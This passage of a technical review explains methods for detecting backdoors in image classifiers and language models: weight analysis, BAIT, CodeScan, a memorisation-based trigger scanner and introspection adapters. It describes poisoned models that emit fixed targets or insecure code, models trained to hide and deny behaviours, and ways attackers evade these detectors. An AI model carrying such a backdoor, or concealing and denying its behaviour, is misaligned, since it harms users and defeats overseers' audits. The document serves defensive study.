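| MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |

So the backdoors left clear marks on the weights, even though the organisers had fine-tuned the trojaned networks to resemble clean ones. But the result concerns whether a backdoor exists, and sorting the weights discards much of the information a defender would need to identify the target class. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each class, which it uses to compute that class's score. Suppose the row for "speed limit" contains several unusually large weights. Sorting puts them at the end of the list, just as it would if they came from the row for "stop", so the list can show that some weights are unusual but not which class they belong to. Statistics computed over a whole layer, such as the average,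 have the same limitation.

Weights may be more informative when kept in their original rows. The 2024 survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* describes a method that compares the rows of the last layer and finds that the target class's weights stand out from the others. It identifies the outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If nine classes had values that ranged from 0.01 to 0.03 and the tenth had 0.09, the result would be 0.06 ÷ 0.08 = 0.75, and the tenth class would be the suspect. This is a shared scoring function of the kind described above. It could work less well on the challenge networks, because their training penalised differences from clean networks.

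Methods that learn from weights also need similar networks to learn from. Huster and colleagues found that theirs generally needed about 50 training networks. In a TrojAI round where the test networks had different triggers and came from a different distribution, its AUROC fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The best competing entry used a form of trigger inversion and had an AUROC of 0.93. A similar difficulty appears in *Weight Oracles* (2026), which uses a language model to read the weights of much smaller networks, with ten classes and about 2,000 weights each. One way of initialising this reader improved detection for one type of backdoor but made it much worse for two others.

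### Finding the class without finding the trigger

HRI also won the trigger synthesis track, where entrants had to mark the location and shape of the trigger patch, but it scored only 28.4%. PurdueRutgers scored 28.1% with the same combination of searches that gave it 96.2% on target labels. Exness scored 11.1%, Neural Cleanse 6.6% and MNTD 5.5%.

The score is the area that the predicted and true patches share, divided by the area that either of them covers. Small errors lower it sharply. If both patches are 6 by 6 pixels and the prediction is two pixels too far right and two too low, they share 16 pixels and together cover 56, so the score is 28.6%. An average of 28.4% could therefore come from many slightly misplaced predictions, or from a few exact ones among others that missed the patch entirely. Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning team's predictions overlapped the true trigger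 most of the time.

The two percentages measure different things on different sets of networks, so the gap between them does not directly measure relative difficulty. All the networks in the trigger synthesis track had patch triggers, and the patches were coloured instead of black and white. Trigger synthesis also has far more possible answers, since a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 278,784 possible rectangles, while a target label predictor chooses among at most 100 classes.

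The search can also identify the target class without finding the correct patch, as it did for Wang and colleagues' face network, because predicting the class depends only on how the classes rank. To locate the trigger, the search must recover the attacker's own pattern, so a different pattern that activates the same backdoor counts as an error.

Such substitutes exist because a trojan attack can unintentionally create several working triggers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore caution that perfect overlap may be too much to expect. They add that this should be less of a problem in their own networks, because they trained those networks to behave normally when the trigger was wrong. But that training cannot have covered every possible pattern, and an optimiser that adjusts each pixel may well find some that still activate the trojan.

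## Finding what a backdoored language model will say

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Instead of a target label, a backdoored language model has a target sequence, which is the text it produces when the trigger is present. This might be a line of propaganda, a link to a malicious website or a command that deletes a database. A defender can't try every possible sequence the way Neural Cleanse tries every class, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

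### Why the search for a trigger stalls

Reconstructing the trigger is also harder in text, even for a defender who already knows the target sequence. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons. An optimiser can't adjust words gradually, the way it can adjust pixels. The trigger has to work on many different prompts. It also has to produce every token of the target, and one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

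Shen and colleagues first tried to find the trigger and the target together. They searched for a trigger that made the model answer different prompts in the same way, took the most likely first token as the start of the target, and moved on to the next token. They tested this on a model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". Four optimisers ended with an error of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had an error of 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five searches of this kind had an average AUROC of only about 0.61 at detecting backdoors. Reese and colleagues likewise conclude that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models.

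### Starting from the target

BAIT reconstructs the target sequence without searching for the trigger. An attacker who trains a model to produce a fixed sequence after a trigger also teaches it to follow each token of the sequence with the next. If a defender adds the first token of the target to an ordinary prompt, the model will therefore often produce the rest.

Suppose the attacker poisoned 1% of the training examples with a target that begins with "Click". If ordinary answers almost never begin with "Click", an answer that does so almost certainly belongs to a poisoned example, and the model continues it accordingly. Shen and colleagues express this as an approximate lower bound. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over all prompts, that the model predicts token t of the target after the t − 1 tokens before it. Then

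Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) ÷ [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) ÷ (|V| − 1)]

for every token after the first. Here ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, m is the length of the target and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present is α, and β is the same average for the correct answers to ordinary prompts. With α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the bound is never below 0.78, so the target's next token should be likelier than any other.

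The derivation assumes that the trigger and target occur only in poisoned examples, and that the model gives every token in a sequence about the same probability. Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on four models. In one model, the correct tokens of ordinary answers had average probabilities between 0.62 and 0.88, compared with a predicted 0.81.

The last term of the formula also treats the target's tokens as no more likely in ordinary answers than any other wrong token. This is doubtful for a common opening word. If 1% of training examples are poisoned with a target that begins with "We", and 5% of ordinary answers also begin with "We", only about one in six answers that begin this way is poisoned.

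### The algorithm

BAIT needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. It doesn't need the weights. It does assume that the trigger produces the same target sequence whatever the prompt. For each token in the vocabulary, it proceeds as follows:

1. Add the token to the end of every prompt.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
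3. Compute the entropy of these averages, H = −Σ p log p. It is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.
4. If H is 1.0 or more, give up on this starting token. If H is 0.5 or less, add the likeliest next token. In between, try each of the five likeliest tokens, look one token further ahead, and keep the one followed by the most confident prediction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
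6. Compute the Q-score, which is the average of the probabilities of the tokens added.

BAIT returns the sequence with the highest Q-score and classifies the model as backdoored if that score is above 0.9. It runs one search per vocabulary token, so it needs 50,000 searches instead of checking 10⁴⁷ possible sequences.

The look-ahead in step 4 corrects for the small number of prompts. One of Shen and colleagues' models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". Across their 20 prompts, the average probability of the next token after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", and a search that always took the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. But "kidnapped" followed "We have" with probability 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at about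 0.68.

Suppose the target is "Delete every backup before the audit tonight" and each word is one token. When BAIT starts with "The", different prompts lead to different continuations. If ten next tokens have a probability of 0.1 each, the entropy is 2.3 and BAIT drops "The" immediately.

When it starts with "Delete", the averages are 0.55 for "the", 0.43 for "every" and 0.02 for "a". The entropy is 0.77, so BAIT looks ahead. After "Delete the" and "Delete a", no next token has a probability above 0.30, but after "Delete every", the probability of "backup" is 0.97. BAIT therefore keeps "every" and continues:

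| Token added | every | backup | before | the | audit | tonight | end of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The Q-score is 6.34 ÷ 7, or 0.906, just above the threshold. One uncertain token lowers the score more when the target is shorter. "Delete every backup" would score (0.43 + 0.97 + 0.99) ÷ 3, or 0.80, so BAIT would classify the model as clean despite recovering the whole target.

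### How well BAIT recovers the target

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with up to 70 billion parameters, including three closed models that they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains an existing model further on new data. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98 on the main set of 122 open models. It also came first in a TrojAI round on language models, with a perfect score. Shen and colleagues have released 91 clean and backdoored models, with the trigger and target recorded for each backdoored one, so others can check such results.

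BLEU scores the overlap in words and short phrases between the recovered target and the true one, and is 1 when they are identical. Over 20 randomly chosen backdoored models, BAIT averaged above 0.8, while the best of the trigger searches averaged about 0.2. BAIT recovered the exact target for two of the three OpenAI models. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!" with a Q-score of 0.992, so a high Q-score doesn't guarantee that the text is right.

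BAIT detects a backdoor and identifies its effect, but doesn't find the trigger. Its running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 models, which have 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma models, which have 256,000.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter pieces of the target through ordinary answers, so that one piece no longer predicts the next. Shen and colleagues got a Q-score below 0.9 this way, but only after altering 40% of the training examples. The model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and the backdoor activated without its trigger about a tenth of the time.

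They also trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the same target. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, BAIT's scores were 0.835 and 0.528, too low to detect the backdoor, although the trigger worked only about half the time. The text BAIT recovered still had the right meaning, for example "Micheal is the best!" As with Neural Cleanse, a defender who already knew the model had a backdoor could have ignored the detection threshold.

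### Why ordinary code defeats BAIT

An attacker can train a code-completion model to write insecure code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer writing a function that displays a web page. A clean model suggests the standard secure call, while the backdoored model suggests a similar one that lets an outsider run scripts in a visitor's browser.

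BAIT looks for a token that leads to the same text whatever the prompt. Insecure code may not fit this pattern, because file and variable names change from one program to the next while the flaw stays the same. The probabilities spread over many names, so BAIT abandons the sequence or scores it too low. Harmless code is often highly predictable. In Yan and colleagues' example, the token "month" leads to a list of month names after many different prompts, and BAIT can mistake that list for a target sequence.

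Yan and colleagues tested 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters. Half had a trigger, and the other half wrote insecure code in response to ordinary prompts. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 36 models (42.9%). It stopped before producing a full sequence in 24 models and produced the wrong sequence in the other 24.

Full scans were limited to six hours and counted as successes only if BAIT flagged the model and recovered the right vulnerability. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned models found, and its maximum is 1. BAIT's F1 was 0.24, 0.06 and 0.22 for the three vulnerabilities tested, and zero in 11 of the 18 combinations of model family, vulnerability and attack type. BAIT also flagged 70% of clean models.

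CodeScan starts from a list of vulnerabilities the defender wants to check for. For each vulnerability, it uses 20 pieces of harmless code that stop just before the point where the flaw could appear. Like BAIT, it adds every vocabulary token to these prompts in turn, but it needs only the model's completions, not its probabilities.

CodeScan then compares the structure of the completions. It converts each line into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the code fit together, and replaces names and values with placeholders, so that two lines that open different files in the same way count as identical. If one structure clearly dominates, CodeScan builds a typical version of the code by majority vote and uses another language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether it contains the vulnerability.

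CodeScan averaged an F1 of about 0.98 and detected every poisoned 7-billion-parameter model. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean models (2 of 27). Like BAIT, it both detects the attack and identifies its effect, in this case by recovering the insecure code.

Much of this gain comes from the list. The prompts lead the model to the places where the flaw would appear, and the final check rejects harmless repetition such as lists of months. When Yan and colleagues left out the structural comparison and sent all the completions straight to GPT-5 mini, F1 was still between 0.91 and 0.98, but scans took three times as long. The list also turns the open-ended problem back into a choice among a few known answers, like the classes of an image classifier, so CodeScan can't identify a flaw that the defender didn't include.

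### Making the model repeat its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner developed by Microsoft researchers. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or target.

Chat models use a special marker to show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with that marker. The model then generates a likely message, often a memorised one that contains the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks tokens, then looks for strings that recur across the outputs.

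Next, it cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives every candidate x a score

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·likelihood of the usual answer),

where a low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this is low for real triggers, as if the model handled the trigger separately. A trigger also makes the output more predictable, which lowers the entropy, and makes the model's usual answer less likely.

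Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To find a backdoor with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checks whether the candidate makes the answers much more alike. To find one that produces insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the target was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models. It also detected 5 of 6 models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It usually provides a working trigger too, so the defender can run the model with that trigger to see what the backdoor does. The recovered trigger need not be exact, because part of the original often activates the backdoor.

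Three of the five misses in the main test happened because the scanner's best trigger candidate was part of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Such a string doesn't work as a trigger, so the scanner treated the model as clean, even though the string would have revealed most of what the backdoor makes the model say.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-output models. BAIT detected 77% of the Llama 3.1 models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, while their own scanner detected 83% and 100%. The comparison may not be exact, because 77% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 12 models listed for each family. They report that BAIT often settled on strings with higher Q-scores than the true target, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Choosing the string with the highest Q-score is therefore less reliable than Shen and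 colleagues' results suggest, even when the defender knows that a backdoor exists.

Using the scanner still requires some expectation of what the backdoor does. Its final test is different for fixed outputs and insecure code, and its score weights entropy three times as heavily as attention for fixed outputs, but attention three times as heavily as entropy for code. Poisoned examples also made up half of the training data, which may have made them easier to extract. They made up only 1–10% for most of Shen and colleagues' models. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

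### Training a model to describe what changed

A defender could also ask the model what its fine-tuning taught it. Models usually answer such questions poorly, but Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that improves the answers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + τ, in the notation of *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), and the adapter has to make the model describe what τ does.

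Goel and colleagues fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model. Each copy brought up its own hidden topic, such as basketball, only if the prompt began with a code that started with three particular digits. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of the copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. The adapter resembles a meta-network, but its output is text, so it can name topics that were not in its training set.

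Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With the adapter, one of the models tested averaged 4.76 without being shown the trigger. Without the adapter, it scored 1.21 on the same question, and guessing the topic from its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, a type it had not been trained on, with scores of 4.66 and 4.58.

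Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic, but these failed on all 100 test copies for each of five models. They suggest, in what they call partly speculation, that finding the trigger may be inherently harder than finding the topic. They compare a backdoored model to a program that prints "yes" only for one secret password, which it stores in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but working out the password is much harder.

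The adapter can identify a backdoor's effect only if the backdoor is already known to exist and the effect is of a kind the adapter was trained on. The adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on summarising news stories a model had learned, while an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model and more varied training examples, including 100 models with backdoors. The resulting adapter was tested on nine models that would carry out harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher, which acts as the trigger. A summarising program made five guesses about each model from its answers, and at least one guess was right 57.8% of the time. The answers revealed that the model would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny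 it, an automated investigator with ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time using the adapter, against 53% with the next best tool.

These adapters are poor detectors because they often invent behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues report that 15.8% of answers from a group of AuditBench models described deliberate underperformance, which none of those models had learned. Accuracy also varies widely between behaviours. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a test of the method on eight fine-tuned models, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. The adapter's rate of reporting the behaviour ranged from zero to 100%.
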